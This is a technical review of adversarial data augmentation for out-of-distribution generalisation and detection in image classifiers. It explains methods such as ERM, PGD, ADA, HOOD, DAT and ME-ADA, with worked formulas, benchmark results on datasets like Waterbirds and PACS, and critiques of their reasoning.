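# Adversarial data augmentation for out-of-distribution generalisation and detection

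## What the synthetic samples are for

Adversarial data augmentation enlarges a machine-learning model's training set. A training program uses the model's own gradients to find a change to an existing example that pushes the model's output in a chosen direction, then trains the model on the changed example. Researchers have applied the method mostly to image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and to segmentation models, which do the same for each pixel. They want a model that stays accurate when familiar objects appear in unfamiliar conditions and that rejects objects belonging to none of its classes.

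Both aims concern test data that differ from the training data. A data distribution is a joint probability P(X,Y) over inputs X and labels Y. Test images from the same distribution as the training set are in-distribution (ID) data, and images from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD) data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of shift from the training distribution. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but the correct label for a given input does not. For example, a dog in a raincoat against a dark background is still a dog. OOD generalisation means classifying correctly under this kind of shift. Under semantic shift, the test data contain classes that were absent from training, as when a cat-and-dog classifier receives a fox. OOD detection means recognising inputs from these unknown classes and rejecting them.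 Tamang and colleagues write semantic shift as a change in P(Y|X), while *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) writes it as a change in P(Y), and the fox example fits both definitions.

### Birds on land and water

The Waterbirds dataset shows both problems. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by combining photographs of birds with separate photographs of scenery. The model must label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes the water backgrounds as oceans and natural lakes and the land backgrounds as bamboo and broadleaf forests, with 95% of each kind of bird on its usual background in the training set. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the counts: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds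 on land.

The ordinary way to train a classifier on such data is to minimise its average loss. The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label, and training looks for the weights θ that make the average over all n training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

This procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), is the baseline for every method in the field. It works when the test data resemble the training data, because the average loss over a large sample then approximates the average loss over future inputs. That argument no longer holds when the test distribution differs from the training distribution.

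Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network this way and measured 97.3% average accuracy on test data with the training distribution. On the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, accuracy was 60.0%. The average hides this easily. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the training images, so a model could misclassify 40% of such a group and lose less than half a percentage point overall. Nor did the training figures give any warning, since the network classified every group in the training set perfectly. (Sagawa and colleagues' remedy was to minimise the loss of the worst group instead of the average, a form of worst-case training.)

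All four combinations of bird and background occur in that training set, though some are rare. A harsher experiment in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) put 90% of the birds on their usual backgrounds in training and reversed the relationship for the test. ERM scored 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained on data with no link between bird and background reached 90%, so the birds were recognisable enough, and the ERM model had learned to rely on the background instead.

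A model trained on Waterbirds has only two labels, so it must call even a photograph with no bird, such as a boat on a lake, a waterbird or a landbird. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) tested such models on land and water scenes without birds. The models labelled 93.9% of the images with water backgrounds as waterbirds and 80.7% of those with land backgrounds as landbirds. These forced choices show only that the background drives the label. Whether the model could have flagged the images as unfamiliar depends on a separate score.

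### Measuring generalisation and rejection

To reject unfamiliar inputs, a system needs a familiarity score for each input and a threshold below which it declines to answer. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed the simplest score, the probability that the classifier gives to its top class. According to the same paper, this probability is a misleading measure of confidence when read on its own. Later work has added many other scores.

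Suppose a test contains 100 ID images and 100 images of unknown objects. The tester sets the threshold so that the system accepts 95 of the ID images, and at that threshold it also accepts 30 of the unknown ones. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% acceptance of ID data, is then 30%. A lower FPR95 is better. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses this definition, with ID images as the positive class.

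AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that an ID example gets a higher score than an unknown one, as *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) explains. It does not depend on one threshold. The 200 images above form 10,000 pairs of one ID and one unknown image. If the ID image has the higher score in 9,000 of them, AUROC is 90%. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 50% and an FPR95 of about 95%.

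Neither number measures whether the accepted images received the right label. The measure for OOD generalisation is accuracy under shift, so a model that correctly labels 66 of 100 birds on reversed backgrounds scores 66%.

Ming and colleagues varied the share of birds on their usual background. When the share was 90%, FPR95 for land and water scenes without birds was 74.4% and AUROC was 79.8%. At 50%, where background and bird type are unrelated, FPR95 was still 59.9%. The spread between runs was around 12 points, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but even the lower figure is poor enough that removing the misleading link would not have solved the detection problem.

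Unknown images that look nothing like the training set are much easier to detect. Ming and colleagues also tried a score based on the distance between an image's internal features and those of the known classes. With 70% of birds on their usual backgrounds, this score reduced FPR95 to 0.8% for unrelated images such as house numbers and indoor scenes, but only to 69.4% for bird-free scenes of land and water. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) also tests on such bird-free scenes, and *COOkeD* (2025) notes more generally that unknown classes are harder to detect when the images otherwise resemble the ID data.

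A duck in a forest is a covariate-shifted input, which *COOkeD* counts as ID for the purpose of detection because the classifier ought to handle it. *ClusterMine* (2025) likewise describes the ideal detector as sensitive to semantic shift and robust to covariate shift, and notes that existing supervised detectors fall short of this. Yang and colleagues mention medical images as an exception, since a developer may prefer a model that rejects anything unlike its training data. Outside such cases, a system has to detect semantic shift and also classify covariate-shifted inputs correctly, and these goals can conflict. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain on outlier examples, improved detection but reduced accuracy under covariate shift.

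### Content and style

Ming and colleagues model an image as a function of two sets of features, x = τ(z_inv, z_e). The invariant features z_inv determine the class, and the environmental features z_e may accompany the class without determining it. The corresponding terms here are content and style. In Waterbirds, the shape of the beak and claws is content, and the lake is style.

Whether a feature counts as style depends on the task. Colour often does, since a repainted car is still a car, but Ming and colleagues list colour among the cues that identify a bird. A method that freely recolours its training images may therefore be harmful for images of birds, even if it is harmless for images of vehicles.

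### Finding a perturbation with gradients

During training, the images stay fixed and the program adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss. It does this using the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. To make an adversarial perturbation, the program keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the input image, and changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

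Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step. Their fast gradient sign method adds

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

to the image, where J is the loss and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Each pixel value moves up or down by ε, whichever direction raises the loss.

Tiny changes have a large effect because they add up. If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have average size m, the step shifts its output by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with ε = 0.007 and an average weight size of 0.01, the output moves by about 10.5, although no single value has changed visibly. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. In an experiment on handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images. Training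 on a mixture of clean and perturbed digits reduced this error to 17.9%, whereas training with random noise left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise.

A single step assumes that the loss rises in a straight line. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the update is

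$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here L is the loss, α is the step size, S is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection Π returns any result outside that set to the nearest point inside it. Take a pixel value of 0.50 that may change by at most 0.03, and a step size of 0.01. Three steps upward bring it to 0.53. A fourth would give 0.54, and the projection puts it back to 0.53. (The formula climbs the loss despite the word "descent" in the name. The same procedure can minimise or maximise any objective that has a gradient with respect to the input.)

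An attacker and a training program can run the same code for different purposes. The attacker wants a finished model to make an error, preferably one that a human would not notice. Evaluators who use attacks to measure robustness need a thorough search, and *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that an accurate estimate may take thousands of iterations. In augmentation, the weights keep changing as the model trains, so the program searches for new perturbations against the current model and can stop much sooner. Each search, during which the weights are held fixed, is called the inner optimisation. It provokes errors in order to improve the model, so the method succeeds only if the trained model does better on real images with real shifts.

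Resistance to attacks is weak evidence of better generalisation. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, accuracy improved greatly on perturbed digits, but error on ordinary digits fell only from 0.94% to 0.84%. A change too small to see also cannot turn the background of a Waterbirds image from a lake into a forest. To be useful for that dataset, the search for adversarial samples must target something more specific than a high loss.

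### What to change and which label to give

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Harnessing Out-Of-Distribution Examples via Augmenting Content and Style*, use adversarial augmentation for two purposes. Their method, HOOD, trains one encoder to extract content and another to extract style, then runs a 15-step PGD search for each kind of change. The first search changes the style while keeping the content close to the original, and the sample keeps its class label. The second changes the content while keeping the style close to the original, and the model learns to recognise the result as unknown. Huang and colleagues call these samples "benign" and "malign" OOD data, respectively. This report uses the names style-shifted and content-shifted samples.

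| Training image | Content | Style | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Waterbird | Lake | Waterbird |
| Style-shifted sample | Waterbird | Unfamiliar | Waterbird |
| Content-shifted sample | No known bird | Lake | Reject |

Each target addresses one of the failures on Waterbirds. Samples that keep the label but change the scenery make the scenery an unreliable clue. To address the boat problem, other samples keep the scenery but remove the bird, so the model has to treat a lake without a bird as unfamiliar.

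The rule breaks down when a perturbation changes both the content and the background. If a search meant to alter the background also erases the duck's bill and feet, and leaves much of the lake, a sample labelled "waterbird" teaches the model to predict the class from the water, which is the shortcut it was supposed to remove. If a search meant to alter the content leaves the duck intact and removes only the lake, the rejection target trains the model to reject ducks on land. Rejection is also the wrong target when a content change turns the waterbird into a convincing landbird, because landbirds are a known class.

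Limiting the size of the perturbation does not prevent this. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple using a perturbation no larger in Euclidean distance than one made of random noise. They also tested a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of test images, to keep its prediction under any change within a set limit. On digits they had altered by hand within that limit, the classifier agreed with human labellers only 12% of the time, because it had been trained to keep the original label even when the digit had become a different one.

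A perturbation can also make labels wrong without changing the class so completely. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, consider images that certainly belong to one class until a perturbation makes each of them ambiguous, with a 10% chance that its true class is now a different one. If every image keeps its old label, about 10% of the labels are wrong. To support this account, they trained networks on a fixed set of adversarially perturbed images and saw pronounced overfitting, which they did not see with Gaussian noise of a much larger radius. This evidence is indirect, because nobody relabelled the images. Tramèr and colleagues, for their part, built their examples specifically to change the class. These results therefore don't show how often an ordinary search for a new style damages content.

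A perfect safeguard would be a distance measure that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task, so any practical method must use an imperfect substitute. HOOD uses its learned content encoder, and if that encodes a bill as background, the training target is wrong too.

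## Setting up and solving the worst-case objective

HOOD builds on a method from four years earlier, which later papers call adversarial data augmentation (ADA). Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues introduced it in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2018). They had labelled images from a single source and no samples from the conditions in which the model would later be used. Without a separate encoder for content, they used the classifier's last hidden layer as an imperfect measure of meaning.

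### From the worst distribution to the worst image

ERM minimises the average loss on the source distribution P₀. Volpi and colleagues instead minimise the expected loss on the worst distribution P that lies within a distance ρ of the source:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;(X,Y))]$$

The sup is the highest value over all allowed distributions. If the real test distribution lies within distance ρ of the training distribution, its expected loss cannot exceed this worst case. How useful this guarantee is depends on the choice of distance D.

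For D they chose a Wasserstein distance, which is the lowest total cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability from point to point. It stays finite even when the two distributions have no images in common, as with greyscale and coloured digits. The cost of moving an image x with label y to an image x′ with label y′ is

$$c_\theta((x,y),(x',y')) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert_2^2 + \infty\cdot\mathbf{1}\{y\neq y'\}$$

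where g(x) is the list of activations in the last hidden layer, from which the final layer computes the class scores. Two images can differ in every pixel and still be close together if their activations match. The infinite term forbids any change of label, but it does not check that the label still fits.

Nobody can search over all distributions directly. Volpi and colleagues first replace the limit ρ with a penalty γ on distance, so that the inner problem becomes the maximum of E_P[ℓ] − γD(P,P₀). A large γ makes movement expensive and corresponds to a small ρ. A duality theorem then splits this problem into a separate search for each image:

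$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;(x_0,y_0)) = \sup_x \{\ell(\theta;(x,y_0)) - \gamma\, c_\theta((x,y_0),(x_0,y_0))\}$$

The average of φ over the source images equals the penalised worst case. Under suitable conditions, the gradient of φ with respect to the weights is the ordinary loss gradient at the maximising image x\*. Training therefore consists of finding x\*, giving it the source image's label, and applying the usual weight update.

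### The algorithm and its cost

The procedure alternates between training and searching:

1. Start with n labelled images and the initial weights θ.
2. Take T_min ordinary training steps on the current dataset, θ ← θ − r∇_θ ℓ(θ;(x,y)), where r is the learning rate.
3. Draw n images from the current dataset and copy them.
4. Hold the weights fixed and update each copy T_max times by x ← x + α∇ₓ{ℓ(θ;(x,y)) − γc_θ((x,y),(x₀,y))}, where α is the step size and x₀ is the image the copy started from.
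5. Add the finished copies to the dataset with their original labels.
6. Run steps 2 to 5 K times, then train on the whole enlarged dataset.

Unlike PGD, step 4 uses the gradient itself instead of its sign and has no projection, so only the penalty keeps a copy close to its original. On the first update the two are identical, so the penalty's gradient is zero and only the loss affects how the copy changes.

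Each update in step 4 takes one forward pass through the network, for the loss and the features, and one backward pass, for the gradient at the pixels. With 15 inner steps, the setting for the digit experiments below, generating one synthetic image takes 15 forward and 15 backward passes. For 10,000 digits, that makes 150,000 passes in each direction per round, compared with 3,200 for the 100 training steps before each search, in batches of 32. ADA stores the images and reuses them, which offsets some of this computation, whereas adversarial training that perturbs every batch afresh has to repeat the search each time.

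### How a weak penalty endangers the label

Suppose the last hidden layer has a single feature z, and the model gives the positive class the probability 1/(1+e^(−z)). The decision boundary is at z = 0. An image with a positive label starts at z = 1, where the model gives that label 73%. The search maximises

$$\log(1+e^{-z}) - \frac{\gamma}{2}(z-1)^2$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$z = 1 - \frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{z}}$$

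The last fraction is the probability the model assigns to the wrong class, so an image moves further when the model is less sure of the correct class or when γ is smaller.

| γ | Exact maximiser | Probability of the retained label | Newton estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 66% | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | −2.76 | 6% | −4.04 |

Halving γ from 1 to 0.5 moves the image exactly to the decision boundary, and halving it again moves the image far into the other class, while its label remains "positive".

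This does harm if z measures content, such as the shape of a bill, but not if it measures style, such as the blueness of a lake. The penalty depends only on how far z has moved, so it is the same for content and style when the distance is the same.

Repeated rounds add to the risk. Step 3 can draw a synthetic image from an earlier round, and the penalty then measures distance from that image instead of the original. With γ = 1 and fixed weights, three rounds would move the example to 0.66, then 0.21, then −0.38. (In practice the model trains between rounds, which changes the features and the boundary.)

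### Newton steps and regularisation

Volpi and colleagues offer two interpretations of the procedure. Newton's method approximates a function by a parabola and jumps to the parabola's turning point. They prove that, with a strong enough penalty, the features of the maximising image lie close to

$$g(x_0)+\frac{1}{\gamma}\left(I-\frac{1}{\gamma}\nabla^2_z\ell\right)^{-1}\nabla_z\ell$$

where ∇_zℓ is the slope of the loss in feature space, ∇²_zℓ is the matrix of its curvatures and I is the identity matrix. This is a Newton step that the penalty shortens. The 15 gradient steps on the pixels are a cheap way of approximating it without inverting a large matrix.

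The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and that some image exists for every possible feature vector. The second assumption fails for the many networks whose last hidden layer produces no negative values. The penalty γ must also exceed the maximum rate at which the loss's slope can change, which is 0.25 in the logistic example. In the last column of the table, the estimate is nearly exact for γ = 1, noticeably off for 0.5, and far off for 0.25, where the condition no longer holds.

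The other interpretation treats ADA as a form of regularisation, an extra term in the training loss that discourages some solutions. For a classifier with final-layer weights w_j for class j and predicted probabilities p_j,

$$\phi_\gamma \approx \ell + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\left\lVert w_y-\sum_j p_j w_j\right\rVert_2^2$$

Ridge regularisation, the usual kind, pulls all weights towards zero. This term pulls the weights of the true class and the probability-weighted average over all classes towards each other. It vanishes when the model is certain of the correct label, so it acts mostly on images that the model finds hard. (The main text of the paper prints the factor as 1/γ, but the proof in its appendix yields 1/(2γ). The example agrees with the appendix: for γ = 10, φ exceeds the loss by 0.0037, and the two factors predict 0.0072 and 0.0036.)

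Both results concern small movements under a strong penalty, where the label is fairly likely to stay correct. They give little support for using the weak penalties needed to search for large shifts.

### Digits and street scenes

In the digit experiment, Volpi and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They tested it on house numbers (SVHN), MNIST digits on colour backgrounds (MNIST-M), computer-generated digits (SYN) and handwritten digits from postal mail (USPS). The ADA columns below are for γ = 1.

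| Test set | ERM | ADA, 1 round | ADA, 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 28.3% | 28.4% | 33.5% |
| MNIST-M | 54.8% | 55.7% | 58.4% |
| SYN | 40.6% | 41.8% | 44.1% |
| USPS | 78.9% | 77.8% | 76.8% |

Four rounds brought gains of roughly 3.5 to 5 points on the three unfamiliar-looking test sets, but the model still misread two thirds of the house numbers. On USPS, however, all 44 combinations of γ and K that Volpi and colleagues tried scored below ERM. They explain that USPS closely resembles MNIST, so a search for the worst case moves away from the region where USPS lies.

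They also remark that γ "cannot be properly cross-validated", because no data from the target conditions are available. With two rounds, ADA beat ERM on the three harder test sets for every γ they tried. The choice of γ made little difference, with accuracy on SVHN staying between 29.9% and 32.7% as γ ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁴. At the smallest values the penalty is practically absent, so the 15 steps and their size probably limited how far the examples moved instead.

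To avoid choosing a single γ, they trained seven models with values from 1 down to 10⁻⁶ and, for each test image, used the model with the most confident prediction. This ensemble did better than single models on the harder test sets. They also compared it with an equally large ensemble of ERM models, so the number of models does not explain its advantage. It did not help on USPS either.

The street-scene experiment used SYNTHIA, a set of computer-generated driving images. Each model learned to label pixels from 900 images of one location in one condition, such as a highway at night, and was then tested on two other locations in five conditions. The search ran for 50 steps with K = 1 and γ = 1. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the area where prediction and truth overlap by the total area they cover, for each class, and then averages over the classes.

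ADA improved models trained on the highway in all 50 comparisons. The largest gains came from training on night images. The night model's average score over the five conditions of the New York-like city rose from 11.7 to 20.5. Volpi and colleagues attribute this to the strong bias towards dark scenes that ERM learns from such images. When the source was the New York-like city in spring, however, ADA lowered the score in nine of ten comparisons, and the average on the highway fell from 15.8 to 13.5. Spring scenes are already bright and varied, so there may be less bias to remove, but the experiment does not test this.

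### Penalty or bound, pixels or features

ADA limits the search with a penalty on feature distance, but an inner optimisation can instead use a hard limit on the size of the perturbation, as PGD does. A hard limit caps how far any image can move, while the penalty moves images near the boundary most, and these are the images whose labels are most at risk. In the logistic example with γ = 0.5, the penalty moves the uncertain image from z = 1 to 0, but moves a confident image from z = 5 only to 4.99. A hard limit of 0.5 on the feature would move them to 0.5 and 4.5.

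Volpi and colleagues directly compared penalties on pixel distance and feature distance, using one round and γ = 10⁴, and the feature penalty did better on unfamiliar digits. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022) made a broader comparison in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They tested several adversarial methods on four datasets, mostly with more than one training domain, meaning a group of images that share a style or setting. Colored MNIST contains digits whose colour is a misleading clue to the label. NICO shows objects in different contexts, PACS mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from four locations.

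| Method | Limit on the perturbation | Colored MNIST | NICO | PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None applied | 58.5% | 72.1% | 81.5% | 42.6% |
| Adversarial training | Bound, one per image | 57.9% | 70.5% | 82.0% | 42.6% |
| WRM | Pixel penalty | 57.9% | 68.2% | 80.4% | 26.1% |
| ADA | Feature penalty | 56.3% | 69.5% | 80.2% | 41.2% |
| UAT | Bound, one for all images | 58.7% | 69.1% | 80.7% | 41.9% |
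| DAT | Bound, one per domain | 68.4% | 72.6% | 82.0% | 42.7% |

The feature penalty avoided the pixel penalty's collapse on Terra Incognita, but the pixel penalty scored higher on Colored MNIST, and the two were nearly equal on PACS. ADA scored below ERM on all four datasets. Some of that gap comes from differences between runs, because the ERM figures are from earlier benchmark papers. When Xin and colleagues trained ERM on PACS themselves, it reached 80.6%, close to ADA's 80.2%. ADA's advantage on single-source digits evidently does not carry over to every dataset, especially when the training data already contain several domains.

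### One perturbation for many images

The methods in the last two rows of the table differ from the others in how many images share a perturbation. Universal adversarial training (UAT) finds one perturbation and adds it to every training image. Domain-wise adversarial training (DAT), which Xin and colleagues propose, finds one for each training domain. Both average the gradient over many images before updating the perturbation, so the parts of the gradient that differ from image to image tend to cancel out.

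For a small bound ε, per-image training adds roughly ε·E‖∇ₓℓ‖ to the loss, and a shared pattern adds roughly ε·‖E[∇ₓℓ]‖, where E is the average over images. If brightening a pixel raises the loss on one image and lowers it equally on another, the average gradient at that pixel is zero, but the average gradient size is still positive. If grass fills the lower part of most images in a domain, its gradients point the same way and don't cancel. The hope is that a shared pattern disturbs the background but not the objects, since their shapes and positions vary.

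Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this idea in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* (2022). With fixed settings on four datasets, per-image adversarial training averaged 71.2% and ERM 71.1%. As they enlarged the perturbations on NICO, per-image training lost accuracy sharply, while one shared perturbation per domain held up better. They proposed two variants of the shared perturbation. MAT learns k perturbations for each domain and adds their weighted average to every image in it. LDAT builds a single perturbation for each colour channel by multiplying an N × l matrix by an l × N matrix, where N is the image width and l is small. For N = 224 and l = 10, this factorisation needs 4,480 numbers per channel instead of 50,176, and it favours simple, repetitive patterns.

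| Method | Average of PACS, OfficeHome, VLCS and NICO | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.9% | 28.1% |
| Adversarial training, one perturbation per image | 72.4% | 29.1% |
| MAT | 73.9% | 65.4% |
| LDAT | 73.3% | 52.5% |

On the natural-image datasets, the gains over ERM are one point or less. The gain on Colored MNIST is much larger, but MAT's results there have a spread of 8.1 points. The gain also depends on the number of patterns, k. Accuracy fell to 34.9% with k = 200 and to 23.4%, below ERM, with k = 1,000.

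MAT's weighted average of several patterns, each within the size limit, is itself one pattern within that limit, and any allowed pattern can be written this way. A perfect search would therefore find the same worst perturbation with k = 20 as with k = 1, although Wang and colleagues describe MAT as more flexible because it combines several patterns. If MAT does better than a single shared pattern, the reason must be how the imperfect search proceeds.

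Both papers also chose their Colored MNIST models by accuracy on the test domain. Wang and colleagues say the gaps between methods were marginal when they selected on the training domains. Xin and colleagues report that, in that case, ERM and UAT scored 52.0% and DAT 52.1%. The gain of nearly ten points in the earlier table therefore required test data that a developer would not have. On PACS, the order changed with the selection rule. DAT led by 82.0% to 80.6% under one rule and trailed by 81.7% to 82.3% under the other.

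Xin and colleagues tested the background argument more directly, using photographs whose original backgrounds had been replaced. They trained on objects placed on backgrounds typical of their class and tested on random backgrounds. ERM reached 71.9% and DAT 72.6%, a small gain for a method meant to remove this dependence on backgrounds. With a single training domain, where DAT becomes UAT, the gains on the four datasets shrank to between 0.1 and 1.2 points, less than the variation between runs on most of them. On digits, though, DAT raised USPS accuracy from 76.9% to 81.3%, whereas ADA had lowered it. DAT hardly helped on SVHN, where ADA had improved accuracy most.

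### The link to invariant learning

Xin and colleagues arrived at DAT through a comparison with invariant risk minimisation (IRM). IRM looks for features on which the same final classifier is optimal in every training domain. If water predicts waterbirds strongly in one domain and weakly in another, no single weight on water suits both, so IRM should drop that feature.

The practical version of IRM multiplies the network's output f(x) by a dummy number w and penalises any domain in which changing w from 1 would lower the loss. For a two-class model with logistic loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to w is ℓ′(f)·f(x), and the gradient with respect to the image is ∇ₓℓ = ℓ′(f)·∇ₓf. In a network made of linear pieces with no constant terms, f(x) equals ∇ₓf·x. The two penalties for a domain then become

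$$\text{IRM: } \left(\mathbb{E}[\nabla_x\ell\cdot x]\right)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{DAT: } \lVert\mathbb{E}[\nabla_x\ell]\rVert$$

The IRM penalty and the DAT formula both average the same gradients over the domain, but IRM weights each gradient by the image. Constant terms in the network add another term to the IRM penalty. The DAT formula also assumes a perturbation small enough for the loss to be nearly linear.

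DAT resembles IRM, but the two methods are not interchangeable. A domain can have an average gradient of zero and still incur an IRM penalty. Xin and colleagues obtain an equivalence, up to a constant factor and the constant terms, only when every domain consists of one image and the perturbation is ±εx, which makes the whole image slightly brighter or darker. In practice, DAT uses many images at once and picks whatever pattern raises their loss. The derivation gives a reason to try domain-wise perturbations, but it does not prove that they produce invariant features.

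Wang and colleagues take a different theoretical approach, analysing a linear classifier with one reliable feature and one misleading feature that agrees with the label with probability p. For ERM stopped after a finite time, the lower bound on the classifier's relative reliance on the misleading feature rises steadily with p. With a shared perturbation, and under a further condition on the constants, this bound no longer rises steadily. However, actual reliance may be well above the lower bound, so the theorem does not prove that the method ignores misleading features.

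### Rewarding uncertainty

ADA's search often produces rather small shifts. To push it further, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness*, added a reward for uncertain predictions. Their method, ME-ADA, keeps ADA's alternating procedure and maximises

$$\ell(\theta;(x,y)) + \beta h(x) - \gamma c_\theta((x,y),(x_0,y)), \qquad h(x) = -\sum_i p_i(x)\log p_i(x)$$

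The entropy h is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely, and β sets its weight. In the logistic example with γ = 1 and β = 1, the entropy term moves the maximiser from 0.66 to about 0.51. The term always pulls towards the decision boundary and never past it, so it favours the region where a retained label is most doubtful.

Zhao and colleagues derive the term from the information bottleneck, a principle under which a model should keep as little information about its input as it needs for the prediction. The adversary does the reverse and looks for inputs that the model compresses badly. The information I(X;Z) between the image X and its features Z is intractable, but it is at least as large as the information between X and the predicted class Ŷ:

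$$I(X;Z) \ge I(X;\hat{Y}) = H(\hat{Y}) - H(\hat{Y}|X)$$

If each image always receives one definite class, the last term, H(Ŷ|X), is zero and only the entropy H(Ŷ) remains. Zhao and colleagues then approximate H(Ŷ) by the average of h(x) over the images. This step is doubtful because h uses the model's class probabilities, and when Ŷ follows those probabilities, the average of h is exactly H(Ŷ|X), the term they had just set to zero. Raising that average would lower the mutual information, other things being equal. ME-ADA is easier to defend as a heuristic that seeks uncertain samples than as a consequence of the information bottleneck.

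Zhao and colleagues report consistent, statistically significant gains on three benchmarks. Later results are more mixed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization*, trained on one domain and tested on the others. On PACS, ADA averaged 61.1% and ME-ADA 60.2%. ME-ADA was slightly ahead on OfficeHome, which has 65 classes of everyday objects (45.4% to 44.8%), and on the much larger DomainNet (24.6% to 24.3%). Both methods beat ERM on all three datasets, by 0.5 to 3.3 points. The entropy term did not lengthen training on PACS, which took 2.10 hours with it and 2.13 without.

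### Changing the optimiser instead of the samples

Zhang and colleagues themselves left the inner objective alone and changed how the model trains on the samples. They treat training as a dynamical system, a process in which each state determines the next. Start training from two almost identical sets of weights, and the gap between them may shrink or grow. The Lyapunov exponent measures the average rate:

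$$\mathrm{LE} = \lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\lVert\delta\theta_t\rVert}{\lVert\delta\theta_0\rVert}$$

where δθ_t is the gap after t steps. A negative exponent means that the two runs converge, and a positive one that they diverge. Zhang and colleagues aim for a value just below zero, the "edge of chaos", where they expect the model to explore more widely without becoming unstable. Their optimiser, LEAwareSGD, estimates the exponent after each step. If it has risen by ΔLE, the learning rate r becomes r·exp(−bΔLE), where b sets the sensitivity. If it has not risen, r stays the same. With b = 0.1, a rise of 0.5 lowers the learning rate by about 5%.

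Zhang and colleagues combined the optimiser with ADA, ME-ADA and AdvST. AdvST searches over the settings of ordinary image transformations. All figures are average accuracies after training on one domain.

| Method | PACS, standard | PACS, LEAwareSGD | OfficeHome, standard | OfficeHome, LEAwareSGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADA | 61.6% | 62.1% | 44.8% | 49.9% |
| ME-ADA | 60.2% | 62.5% | 45.4% | 52.4% |
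| AdvST | 67.1% | 69.5% | 52.6% | 54.4% |

With AdvST, the gain was largest when data were scarce. On a tenth of the PACS training data, accuracy rose from 49.3% to 58.7%. The combination took 1.99 hours on PACS, compared with 1.90 for AdvST alone.

The gains are better established than the explanation for them. Under this rule the learning rate can fall but never rise, so LEAwareSGD is also a schedule for reducing it. Smaller steps alone bring the exponent closer to zero. If the curvature of the loss is 2 in some direction, a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies the gap by 0.8 per step, an exponent of −0.22, while a rate of 0.01 multiplies it by 0.98, an exponent of −0.02. Comparing LEAwareSGD with an ordinary schedule that falls equally fast would show whether the exponent contributes anything more. The comparison above also lacks a run of ERM with the new optimiser. On OfficeHome the optimiser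 added 5.1 points to ADA, while ADA added only 1.2 to ERM, so much of the improvement may have little to do with adversarial samples.

Small differences in these tables deserve caution. Zhang and colleagues list ADA's average accuracy on PACS as 61.1% in one table and 61.6% in another, but the results for individual domains differ much more. The two tables give 52.4% and 40.7% for photographs, and 43.7% and 60.4% for sketches. Those gaps are several times larger than the effect of the entropy term or the optimiser on average accuracy when the models trained on the full PACS data.

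## Perturbing style and content with two opposed objectives

ADA penalises changes to content and style in the same way. HOOD (Huang et al., ICLR 2023) uses separate encoders for content and style, so a search can change one set of features while holding the other nearly fixed. Whether the resulting training targets are correct depends on how well the two encoders separate content from style.

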